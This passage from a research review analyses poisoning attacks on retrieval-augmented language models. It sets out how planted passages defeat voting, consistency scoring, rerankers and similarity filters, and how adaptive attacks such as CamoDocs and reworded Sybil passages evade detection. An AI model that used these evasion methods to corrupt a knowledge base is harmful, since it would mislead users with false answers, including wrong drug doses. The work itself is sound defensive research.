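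Even so, the pattern fits the theory. The defense roughly halves the success of a single planted passage. Two planted passages are still a minority of five, but they often win because the other three don't agree on the right answer. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which apply only when the right answer leads by more than the number of planted votes. Many questions in this test didn't meet that condition, since the undefended system answered only a third of them correctly even without an attack.

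In the undefended column, the first planted passage raised attack success by 42 points and the next two together added about nine, so flooding isn't necessary against a small model with no defense. Extra passages mattered much more against the vote.

Dahal and Xiong found a similar decline with RobustRAG's keyword method, using a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. When the number of planted passages rose from one in five to all five, endorsement rose from 38% to 71% on HotpotQA and from 23% to 57% on Natural Questions. With TrustRAG, which can fall back on the model's memory, endorsement stayed at 11% or below in all four cases. Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none with five, probably because when every passage is planted, there are no scores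 from genuine passages to compare against.

Retrieving more passages can restore an unpoisoned majority if the attacker plants the same number as before. When Li and colleagues planted three passages and retrieved twenty, attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time against RobustRAG and 51.7% of the time against the undefended reader. The longer list presumably brought in more unpoisoned passages, but it can't do that for a question with only two good sources, and an attacker could also plant more. The undefended reader's clean accuracy was only 20% in that run, compared with 33% for five passages in the main experiment, so a small reader may also be less accurate with longer lists.

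These success rates come from string matching, which inflates them. In a rerun on HotpotQA, about 22% of the undefended outputs contained both the correct answer and the attacker's answer, and each counted as a successful attack. Voting didn't help on that benchmark either. Attacks succeeded 75.1% of the time against RobustRAG and 73.5% of the time against the undefended reader.

### TriShieldRAG and its three layers

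If one check can fail, a natural response is to add more. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG so that a planted document would have to pass three checks:

1. The Ingest Guard examines each document before it enters the collection. It scores repetitive wording, suspicious patterns such as a copy of the target question, and distance from the collection's average embedding. It blocks documents that score 0.5 or more.
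2. The Retrieval Scorer ranks the retrieved documents by trust and drops those below 0.35. The trust score combines the document's source label, its consistency with the other retrieved documents, and its relevance to the question.
3. The consensus layer asks Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 to answer from the remaining documents. It accepts an answer if two of the three models agree. Otherwise it removes the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second, final vote.

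Mohanty and colleagues tested the system with the original PoisonedRAG texts, planting five documents for each of 100 questions per benchmark. They then tested an adaptive version that kept the false passages word for word but left out the copied question and used ordinary titles.

| Attack success | Natural Questions: original / adaptive | HotpotQA: original / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79% / 56% | 89% / 86% |
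| TriShieldRAG | 1% / 62% | 10% / 85% |

The first layer had done nearly all the blocking. Every original document scored exactly 0.5, entirely because of the copied question, and was blocked only because the rule covered scores equal to the threshold. Without the copied question, no document scored above 0.31, and all 500 got through. The embedding check was inactive throughout because the code never calculated the average it needed. A working check might have caught some of the adaptive documents, so the experiment doesn't show that every ingest screen would fail.

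Omitting the copied question to evade the defense lowered the attack's success against the undefended system by 23 points on Natural Questions but only three on HotpotQA. This agrees with the PoisonedRAG result that texts for HotpotQA rank well without the question. On both benchmarks, the loss against the undefended system was small compared with the attacker's gain against the defended one.

### Why the consistency score turns around

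Once planted documents pass the first layer, the second layer has to rank them below honest ones. Its trust score is

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Consistency is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents. A 100-word document that shares 60 words with the rest scores 0.6. A document that makes an unusual claim should share fewer words with the others and so score lower.

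Scoring retrieved documents by how well they match one another works as a defense while planted documents are rare. But documents written to support one claim share a lot of wording, so adding a second planted document raises the first one's score. It also replaces an honest document, leaving the remaining honest ones with fewer matches. Once planted documents make up a large enough share of the retrieved set, they score higher than honest ones.

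Mohanty and colleagues first assumed that the score would reverse when planted documents made up 50% of those retrieved, the point at which they become a majority. They measured the reversal at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. With five retrieved documents, the score therefore reverses at the second planted document on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and at the third on MS-MARCO. The Natural Questions estimate was stable, at 20.9% on one half of the questions and 21.9% on the other.

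The figure is probably higher on MS-MARCO because its honest passages already resemble one another, so more planted documents are needed to exceed their consistency. These passages are short web extracts with a lot of standard wording. With no attack, their average consistency was 0.66, compared with 0.56 on Natural Questions and 0.52 on HotpotQA. However, similarity between honest passages can't be the whole explanation, because HotpotQA has the least consistent honest passages but a slightly higher figure than Natural Questions.

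Mohanty and colleagues also tried to predict the turning point with a formula based on the average similarity within each group. They predicted a turning point below 21% for MS-MARCO, but measured 56% and abandoned the formula. An operator would have to measure the turning point on their own collection, and it could shift if the attacker wrote less uniform text.

The source labels made the tests easier for the defense. Planted documents carried a label that gave them a source score of 0.1, while ordinary documents received 0.5. After weighting, this put ordinary documents 0.18 ahead, so an equally relevant planted document needed a consistency score about 0.51 higher to catch up. Even so, when four of the five documents were planted, the most trusted document was planted for 63% of HotpotQA questions, 32% of Natural Questions and 12% of MS-MARCO questions. A real attacker's documents would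 normally carry an ordinary label and avoid this penalty.

### Agreement among models that read the same passages

To isolate the effect of the proportion of poisoned documents, Mohanty and colleagues assembled sets of five documents by hand, each containing zero to five planted ones, and gave them to the last two layers. In the table, agreement is the average share of the panel's vote that went to the winning answer. The last column shows the number of questions, out of 100, for which the retry removed a genuine document.

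| Poison fraction | Attack success | Panel agreement | Honest document removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 20% | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 40% | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 80% | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

All three models read the same documents, so they shared any errors in them. The models can disagree when only some of the documents are planted, since one may rely on a genuine document while another relies on a planted one. When every document is planted, all three models repeat the same story because the documents are consistent with each other.

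The retry depends on disagreement, so it rarely started when every document was false. It started more often on clean sets, where the models sometimes phrased the same correct answer differently. The system treated these differences as conflicts and removed good evidence.

Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. The table supports only a weaker claim, because agreement was almost as high with no planted documents as with five. High agreement can't distinguish the safest case from the worst one, so it is unusable as an acceptance test.

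The table also casts doubt on Mohanty and colleagues' explanation of why TriShieldRAG did six points worse than no defense on Natural Questions. They argue that the second layer ranks honest documents last and the retry then discards them. But in the hand-built sets, the retry removed an honest document only once at a poison fraction of 40% and never at higher fractions. The panel may be a better explanation. The undefended baseline used a single model, whereas two smaller models in the panel could outvote Claude, and they saw this happen on several questions where Claude was right. The penalty also didn't appear on HotpotQA. There is good evidence that the defense gave no protection, but much less that it did harm.

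### Repetition and distinct evidence

Flooding could work on a reader with no voting rule if the reader treats repetition as support. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 passages from the web. On a sample of 200 questions, each model first answered from memory and then received up to ten passages that all argued for the opposite answer. The passages came from different web pages in one condition and were paraphrases of a single passage in the other.

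| Model | Answer flipped: distinct passages | Answer flipped: paraphrases | Passages needed: distinct / paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.4 / 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.3 / 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.3 / 2.0 |

The last column gives the average number of passages needed to change the answer, counting only the cases where it changed. The average was about two, even when both passages came from the same original. Distinct passages worked better when the model was given only one or two, but paraphrases worked better in larger numbers. A careful reader would instead give more weight to distinct passages as the number grew, because additional paraphrases add no new evidence.

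The comparison doesn't prove that models prefer repetition, because the passages may also have differed in quality. About three quarters of the distinct web passages are rated as weak evidence by the dataset's strength scores, while the paraphrases were written by a language model and may be clearer than web extracts. Li and colleagues found the reverse when all the planted passages were written for the attack: giving each one different supporting evidence for the same false answer raised attack success on the undefended reader from 55.8% to 67.8%. Both studies suggest that readers do little to check whether agreeing passages are independent, but they don't settle whether repeated or varied evidence is more persuasive.

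Poisoned passages have less effect when honest passages are also retrieved. When Naphade started with one passage supporting each answer, it took more additional passages to change the models' answers, and extra paraphrases soon had little further effect. In this setup, distinct passages influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although the smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. An attacker therefore gains more from pushing honest passages out of the retrieved set than from adding more false ones.

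### Whether rerankers limit flooding

Many production systems add a reranker between the search and the reader. The search returns perhaps 100 candidates, and the reranker, a slower model that processes each candidate together with the question, picks the few that go to the reader. Because it compares the texts in more detail than an embedding comparison can, it might remove planted passages before they form a majority.

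Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested two rerankers trained on ordinary data with no attack examples. They planted five poisoned passages per question, and the reranker chose five passages from 100 candidates. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as the reader, one of the rerankers cut the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to 34.8%. The average share of poisoned passages fell from 91% to 24%, so they were no longer the majority on average.

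Yang and colleagues got part of this protection by appending the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted passages gained no advantage from already containing it. An operator can easily do the same, but the result doesn't show how well a reranker works without this step.

The gain largely disappeared when the attacker wrote passages to score highly with the reranker. Yang and colleagues based their passages on the kinds of text that rerankers favor, so the attack needed no access to the reranker. These passages made up 56% of the final set, and the attack succeeded on 63.0% of questions. An attacker with the reranker's parameters could also make tiny spelling changes that raised the poisoned share to 84% and attack success to 72.2%. Placing RobustRAG after the reranker reduced the stronger attack's success rate only to 69.2%, while TrustRAG reduced it to 48.0%.

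In other tests, reranking helped less from the start. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, replacing the semantic retriever with a reranker lowered attack success from 55.8% to 47.0%. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten 84.6% of the time without a reranker, 73.2% with one, and 67.3% when keyword search was also added. Larger rerankers helped somewhat more than small ones.

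A reranker can help the attacker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests a related attack, in which planted text contains instructions for the reader model. Reranking ten candidates moved the attacked documents up the list and raised the attack's success by 16.5% on average, and passing only the top five to the reader model then lowered it by 4.6%. Rerankers score passages by relevance, and a false passage that answers the question directly is highly relevant, so reranking is much less useful against such a passage than against clumsy planted text.

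### What hand-built sets and small readers can show

The rise from 2% to 99% in the TriShieldRAG table comes from retrieved sets that Mohanty and colleagues assembled themselves. This is a good way to measure the effect of each additional planted document, because everything else can stay the same. But it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get each number of planted documents retrieved. That requires a real search, and the majority rate in the experiments by Li and colleagues fell by more than half when the planted documents had to compete in one.

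The type of system also matters. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests LightRAG, which organizes documents into a graph of connected facts, on questions about building rules. Raising the number of planted passages from one to five increased attack success from 16% to 22% on one group of questions and from 11% to 27% on another. These rates are far lower than in the other experiments. However, with five planted passages, about 60% of answers lacked the correct value, often because the attack removed it without installing the false one. Attack success rates don't include this harm.

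Most of these experiments used reader models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current commercial models. Their results probably overstate the effect of a single planted passage. When Yang and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of their black-box attack fell from 67.8% to 46.8%. Naphade also found that larger models shifted less toward the retrieved evidence, though the trend was weak. The fitted curve implies that a 70-billion-parameter model shifts only about a third less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

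Flooding may raise an attack's success rate more against a stronger reader, because a single planted passage succeeds less often against it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, one planted passage in five succeeded 48% of the time against the Qwen 7B reader. The same proportion succeeded 13% of the time against the TriShieldRAG panel, which included Claude, but the panel gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time when all five documents were planted. The comparison is rough because the texts and defenses differed, but it suggests that resistance to one false passage doesn't carry over to a full set of them.

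The failure of voting depends less on the size of the reader, the model that extracts an answer from each passage separately. A better reader extracts more correct answers from honest passages, which helps when there are any. It also extracts the planted answers accurately, so if three of five passages contain the same false claim, the false answer wins by three votes to two. The reader can prevent this only by rejecting passages on other grounds, such as a conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

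## Detecting coordinated passages by similarity, and attacks that vary them

Similarity-based detectors respond to flooding by removing unusually tight groups of passages before the reader model answers. Planted passages tend to form such a group because each must be close to the question in meaning and all must support the same false answer. They therefore sit in the dense middle of the retrieved set, so a filter that removes outliers discards the wrong passages. Li and colleagues eliminated all the planted text in only 8% of attacks when they removed passages with unusually low relevance, 17% when they removed isolated passages, and 73% when they removed a dense group.

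*GuardRAG* reports a similar pattern for three published attacks. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted documents were on average closer to one another than to the honest ones. But none of those attacks was designed to keep its planted documents from looking alike.

### How CoordGuard finds a group

CoordGuard, the detector that Li and colleagues built, works on the retrieved set for one question at a time:

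1. An embedding model converts the question and the passages into vectors. It can be a different model from the one the search uses.
2. For each pair of passages, CoordGuard multiplies their similarity by the relevance of the less relevant passage: W = S × min(s₁, s₂), where S is the similarity between the passages, and s₁ and s₂ are their similarities to the question.
3. It rescales these weights to Z = (W − median) / MAD. The median is taken over all pairs for that question, and MAD (median absolute deviation) measures how far a typical pair lies from it.
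4. It links two passages if their Z is above 1. Passages that connect through these links form a component. If no two passages connect, CoordGuard keeps the whole set.
5. It scores each component by multiplying its average similarity, its average relevance and log(1 + number of passages), and selects the component with the highest score.

Because step 2 takes the minimum of the two relevance scores, a pair gets a high weight only if both passages are relevant. With a similarity of 0.9, two passages of relevance 0.8 get a weight of 0.72. If one has a relevance of only 0.3, the weight drops to 0.27. This keeps the detector from reacting to a group of similar passages about an unrelated subject.

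In always-filter mode, CoordGuard removes the selected component whenever one exists. In gated mode, it does so only if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by running ordinary questions on clean data and choosing a percentile of the resulting scores, which requires no examples of attacks.

Step 3 compares pairs only with other pairs for the same question, so some pair nearly always stands out, even without an attack. Always-filter mode removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones. On average, it discarded about half of the five passages.

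### What the filtering costs

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard on the same Natural Questions attacks that defeated voting. Attack success here covers only questions where at least one planted passage reached the reader.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always filter, e5 embeddings | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Always filter, Contriever embeddings | 25.4% | 21.1% |
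| Gate at the 80th percentile, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Gate at the 90th percentile, Contriever | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Gate at the 95th percentile, Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |

Always filtering, the strongest setting, cuts attack success by more than two thirds, but it is hard to recommend for this collection. The reader answered 15.5% of questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval added about 17 points, and always filtering removed nearly 14 of them. Setting the gate at the 80th percentile barely reduces clean accuracy, but a third of attacks still succeed. TrustRAG's clustering stage alone already provided part of that benefit, with 31.3% of attacks succeeding in the same setup and clean accuracy of 29.9%.

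The cost depends on the collection. On HotpotQA, always-filtering cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The protection comes from removing the right passages. When Li and colleagues removed the same number at random, attacks still succeeded 46.9% of the time. The exact score matters much less, since picking the largest component or the most relevant one worked about as well.

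CoordGuard is weakest when the attacker plants only one passage or fills the whole retrieved set. A single planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble, and it succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for two and 8.1% for three. Voting did about as badly against one planted passage, at 22.8%. When the attacker planted five passages and the search returned five, attack success rose to 38.3%, because removing the densest part of a fully planted set leaves only planted passages.

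### Adaptive tests of CoordGuard

Li and colleagues also attacked their own detector in several ways. Paraphrasing the planted passages made them easier to detect. Giving each passage different evidence for the same false answer made the attack stronger against an undefended reader. But its success rate against always-filter mode hardly changed (14.4% compared with 15.1%), because the passages still discussed the subject of the question and so their embeddings stayed close together.

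Other changes were more effective. Passages written to be less coordinated succeeded 29.0% of the time against the filter and 55.0% without it, so the attacker gained a good deal while giving up little. In another test, the attacker generated spare passages and chose those that lowered CoordGuard's score, which raised attack success from 18.0% to 21.9%. When the attacker also checked which passages misled the reader, success reached about 23% with the filter and 74% without it.

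The gate is easier to evade at strict thresholds. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, choosing low-scoring passages reduced how often the gate acted on attacked questions from 33% to 13%, and attacks then succeeded 50.5% of the time. At the 80th percentile, the same tactic gave no clear advantage.

These results are better than those of most defenses under adaptive attack, but they don't establish how CoordGuard would perform against a determined attacker. Li and colleagues didn't test attacks optimized against the complete system, the kind that has broken many earlier defenses.

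### GuardRAG and filters for whole collections

GuardRAG uses almost the same signals but is designed to intervene less often. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). It then merges nearby documents step by step into clusters, up to a distance limit that it calculates for each question.

GuardRAG sets the limit by finding each document's distance to its nearest neighbor, sorting these distances, and taking the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. If this limit exceeds a cap estimated from clean searches, GuardRAG forms no clusters. Otherwise, it scores each cluster of three or more documents by relevance, size and compactness, and removes the one with the highest score. Because of the cap and the minimum cluster size, GuardRAG can leave a clean set intact, which CoordGuard's always-filter mode mostly cannot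 do.

With five planted documents among the ten, GuardRAG cut the success of the PoisonedRAG attack on GPT-4o from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions. With the older Llama 2 13B, success fell from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 80% to 2% on Natural Questions. These results come from only 100 questions per benchmark and from the original PoisonedRAG texts, which all contain a copy of the question that makes their embeddings more similar.

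The paper's two adaptive tests differ greatly in strength. In the first, the attacker split five planted documents into groups of three and two with different content, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. But GuardRAG removes just one cluster per question and still removed 99% of the planted documents, so the two groups must nearly always have been in the same cluster. The test therefore shows little about an attacker who separates them.

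In the second test, the attacker had feedback from the defense and chose five of fifteen candidate documents. The attack success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without the defense, and accuracy fell to 64%.

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole collection for groups of very similar documents before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbors and keeps only links whose similarity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above average. It then deletes every group of three or more documents that all link to one another. On HotpotQA, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%.

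CleanBase missed an average of 5.7% of the documents from the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and 34.2% of those from the white-box version, which optimizes each document separately and so makes them less alike. The rule also needs at least three documents, so two planted documents can't form a suspicious group by themselves. Jin and colleagues found that attackers who used fewer or less similar documents could largely evade detection, but their attacks then succeeded less often. CleanBase is still useful against flooding, but a single passage can mislead a small reader model.

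### Different words, same meaning

The simplest similarity filter divides the number of distinct words two passages share by the total number of distinct words across the two, and flags pairs that score above a threshold. This catches an attacker who posts the same text many times.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, built an attack that avoids this filter. For each question, the attack uses six polymorphic Sybil passages that support the same false answer in different words, with an average word overlap of about 0.3. For comparison, they made groups of six nearly identical passages and ran several filters on both kinds.

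| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | False alarms on honest pairs about one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The result in the first row is largely due to Lee and Kim discarding varied groups whose word overlap was above 0.6, so the other rows are more informative. Varied wording defeats a filter that compares words, but a filter that compares meaning still catches 86% of the groups at a threshold of 0.95.

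The false-alarm rate at that threshold applies to a single pair of passages, and ten retrieved passages contain 45 pairs. If all ten concerned the same topic and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 56%.

Earlier tests also suggest that rewording alone isn't enough to evade detection by similarity. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) tested RAGDefender, which combines clustering with counts of shared keywords. With twice as many planted passages as honest ones, attacks succeeded 8% of the time after paraphrasing, 12% after synonym substitution, and 15% when the attacker minimized the similarity between passages. However, in its mode for simple factual questions, RAGDefender splits the retrieved set in two and removes at least one passage even when there is no attack.

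### Four outcomes instead of one

Varied wording also changes how the reader answers. For each of 500 questions, Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5 72B ten passages: six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two fillers. They sorted the outputs into four outcomes: the correct answer, the attacker's answer (a hijack), an abstention, or some other wrong answer, which they call drift.

| Planted passages | Correct | Hijacked | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
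|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Attack success is measured only by the second column, where the near-identical passages look almost harmless. But the reader gave slightly fewer correct answers with them than with the varied passages. Varied wording works better for an attacker who wants a specific false answer, while copies may work just as well for one who only wants to make the system useless.

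The size of the gap between 4.0% and 22.8% should be treated with some caution. It comes from one reader, and it isn't clear why six copies of one false claim would so often produce a third answer. In an earlier version of the benchmark, about a third of the groups mainly supported a different answer from the recorded target, and Lee and Kim had to correct the records. Any such errors left in the near-identical groups would cause hijacks to be counted as other wrong answers. Their scoring also requires an exact match. When one of them checked by hand 250 answers from clean runs that had been scored as wrong, about 15% contained the correct answer.

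Lee and Kim emphasize that abstentions and other wrong answers made up 47% to 66% of outputs when the planted passages had to compete in a real search. This overstates the damage that the attack success rate misses, because the two outcomes together were slightly more common without an attack. Tracking the questions that the reader model answered correctly on clean data is more informative. When Qwen2.5 72B then received the six planted passages, it kept 30% of those correct answers, switched to the attacker's answer on 26%, abstained on 31%, and gave another wrong answer on 12%. The attack success rate therefore counts well under half of the correct answers lost.

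The same breakdown makes CoordGuard look less effective. Li and colleagues reran the questions on which the undefended reader gave the attacker's answer, this time with always-filtering. Only 12% still produced the attacker's answer, but just 21% produced the correct one, and 61% produced a different wrong answer, since removing the planted passages doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Filling the empty slots with lower-ranked passages raised the share of correct answers to 40%, but those passages came from a source with no planted text. Refilling from a ranking that contained more planted passages brought overall attack success back to about 45%.

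### CamoDocs and attacks that disperse passages

A stronger attacker can vary the embeddings themselves. In CamoDocs, each planted document combines harmless text on the subject with text that supports the false answer. Jung and colleagues alter words in the harmless part so that the documents for one question spread apart in embedding space. They use a public embedding model, since the attacker doesn't have access to the victim's. The documents also leave out the target question, which removes another source of similarity.

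The attack was tested on TrustRAG with ten planted documents per question, using HotpotQA questions and Llama 3.1 8B as the reader. Ordinary false documents succeeded 8.7% of the time. Mixing in harmless text and splitting the documents into pieces raised this to 11.5%, dispersing the embeddings raised it to 28.7%, and the complete attack reached 29.1%. Random word changes reached only 16.3%, so most of the gain came from deliberate dispersal.

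The results vary much more across benchmarks. The table gives attack success averaged over seven defenses with the same reader, and against TrustRAG alone.

| Benchmark | Seven defenses: PoisonedRAG / CamoDocs | TrustRAG: PoisonedRAG / CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.9% / 60.8% | 8.2% / 29.1% |
| Natural Questions | 41.9% / 31.6% | 6.1% / 9.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 42.9% / 24.7% | 12.4% / 15.6% |

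CamoDocs is clearly the better attack only on HotpotQA. On the other two benchmarks, it does worse on average and only slightly better against TrustRAG, probably because documents without the question rank lower, which matters less on HotpotQA. When Jung and colleagues added the question back, average success rose to 43.4% on Natural Questions and 46.9% on MS-MARCO. But on HotpotQA, success against TrustRAG dropped from 29.1% to 10.4%, and a simple filter for copies of the question stopped most of the attacks.

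The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because text that brings a planted document closer to the question also brings it closer to the other planted documents. Similarity filters exploit this trade-off, which an attacker can escape most easily when documents can rank well without copying the question.

Attack success also depends on the strength of the reader model. With GPT-5.4-mini on HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded 23.9% of the time against TrustRAG, compared with 5.6% for PoisonedRAG. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 8.3% and 3.7%. TrustRAG also uses the model's prior knowledge, so these numbers don't measure clustering alone. The seven defenses tested did not include CoordGuard or GuardRAG. CoordGuard makes its comparisons within each retrieved set, so it might respond differently to dispersed documents.

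Other attacks rely on the same idea. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) spreads a false claim over five documents that are partly harmless and play different rhetorical roles. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that alters genuine documents. In its plots, a straight line separates PoisonedRAG texts from honest ones, but the altered documents are much harder to tell from honest ones. According to the paper, however, such documents may target a particular question less precisely.

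### Honest sources also cluster

Honest passages on the same subject often resemble one another (benign co-relevance) because news sites reprint agency reports and reference sites copy one another. Embeddings can't easily distinguish this resemblance from an attack, since they capture a passage's subject much better than whether its claim is true.

This limits how well any threshold can work. Across seven embedding models, CoordGuard's score ranked a random attacked set above a random clean one between 66% and 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a threshold that triggered on 10% of clean questions, the gate acted on 51% of attacked ones. If one question in a thousand were under attack, there would be about 200 false alarms for each attack caught. An operator could accept that many false alarms if the filter only dropped spare passages, but an alarm would be a poor basis for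 accusing a source or banning a contributor.

When CleanBase filtered the whole HotpotQA collection, it wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate documents, or about 200,000 of 5.2 million. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because other documents contain the same information. That is probably right for popular subjects, but if a fact appears only in three similar pages, the method deletes all three and the fact is lost.

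In a test of GuardRAG, accuracy was 90% on clean data and stayed there when near-exact copies of correct passages were added, which the duplicate filter removed. When paraphrases were added instead, the filter kept them, the clustering stage classified them as an attack, and accuracy fell to 72%.

In another case, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five planted documents named Montgomery County and four honest ones named Lehigh County, the correct answer. All nine formed one cluster, which GuardRAG removed, leaving the reader with a page of apartment listings. The reader still answered correctly, presumably from memory, so the benchmark recorded a success even though the system had discarded all its evidence.

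On clean Natural Questions data, 80% of the questions where CoordGuard reduced accuracy depended on a single source, and CoordGuard had removed that source's passages as a group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so better duplicate removal would have helped little. Similarity filters are therefore most likely to remove good evidence when there is little of it, which is also when flooding is easiest.

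## Experiments with falsehoods close to what the model believes

A similarity filter can do little about a single planted passage, because there is no other planted passage for it to resemble. A defense based on the model's prior can still check the passage's claim against what the model already believes. This check is most useful when the claim is far-fetched, so an attacker who expects it can plant a near-prior falsehood, a false answer that the model already considers fairly likely.

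### Distance from the prior

Researchers commonly measure how far a claim is from the prior by the probability that the model gives the claim without retrieval, where a lower probability means a greater distance. For numbers and dates, another common measure is the gap between the claimed value and the model's closed-book answer. The two measures can disagree. A model that answers 20 mg may give 40 mg a higher probability than 21 mg, because tablets come in standard sizes.

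Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 20 mg. Without retrieval, the model gives 20 mg a probability of 0.6, 25 mg a probability of 0.15 and 200 mg a probability of 0.001, and spreads the rest thinly over other values. A simple defense rejects any retrieved claim whose probability is below a cutoff:

| Cutoff | 20 mg (0.6) | 25 mg (0.15) | 200 mg (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
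| 0.01 | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
| 0.2 | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.7 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A cutoff of 0.01 stops the tenfold overdose but not the 25 mg claim. Stopping both requires a cutoff above 0.15, and at 0.2 the only dose that passes is the one the model would have given without retrieval. That cutoff would also reject 25 mg if it had become the recommended dose. More generally, the probabilities of competing answers sum to 1, so at most 1/c of them can reach a cutoff of c. That allows up to 100 answers at 0.01, five at 0.2 and only one at any cutoff above 0.5.

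The attack works only if the model is somewhat uncertain about the correct dose. If the model gave 20 mg a probability of 0.98, the wrong doses would share the remaining 0.02, and a cutoff slightly above 0.02 would stop all of them.

Astute RAG and TrustRAG compare text generated from the model's memory with the retrieved passages, without using probabilities, so their cutoff is implicit and hard to measure. In the example, TrustRAG's single closed-book answer would be 20 mg, which conflicts with a passage that gives 25 mg. That answer would not show that the model also assigned substantial probability to 25 mg. The model would still have to choose between the two figures.

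### How acceptance changes with the size of the error

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied this distance systematically. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and then changed that answer. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, a language model made slight, significant and comical changes, such as replacing Miami with Fort Lauderdale, the fictitious Marisole and Miameme, respectively.

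Models accepted the altered value less often as the change grew. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both models are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the rates.

Higher confidence also reduced acceptance, but not by much. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the closed-book answer. Depending on the subject, each ten-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered acceptance by 1 to 4.5 points. Even at the top of that range, a model that was 90% confident would accept the document only 18 points less often than one that was 50% confident.

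Individual cases don't always follow the trend. The benchmark gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. It kept that answer when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg, which is further from 20 than 12 is. The factors multiply the true value, so they measure distance from the prior only when the model's own answer is correct. Some reference answers are also wrong. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating, which would require a speed of about 200 meters per second.

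These results come from tests in which the model was given a single document. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, the models accepted the false value less often. The rate fell from 58% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 24% for Claude Opus.

They also tried a correction that generates one answer with the document and one without, then keeps the answer with the higher average word probability. A better version, which compares each probability with the usual range for answers generated the same way, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. GPT-4o wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own mistaken answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%. Llama 3 wrongly kept its own answer in 18.8% of cases, also up from 2.1%. These scores combine small and large changes to the correct value. The correction probably helps least with small changes, where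 the false value already seems likely to the model.

### Coherent passages and newer models

The wording around a false claim can matter as much as the claim. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, collected each model's closed-book answer with a supporting passage, then contradicted it in two ways. In one, they swapped the answer for another of the same type without changing the rest of the passage. In their example, London replaced Washington, D.C., as the US capital, but the text still mentioned the Washington Monument. In the other, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer.

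Models often kept their own answer when a false one was swapped into an existing passage, but they usually adopted the false answer when it came from a newly written passage. Given two newly written passages and none supporting its own answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, not counting replies of "uncertain". Some of the false answers were very far from what the models believed, such as a passage naming Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France. A false answer's closeness to the model's belief therefore seems to matter little when no other passage contradicts it.

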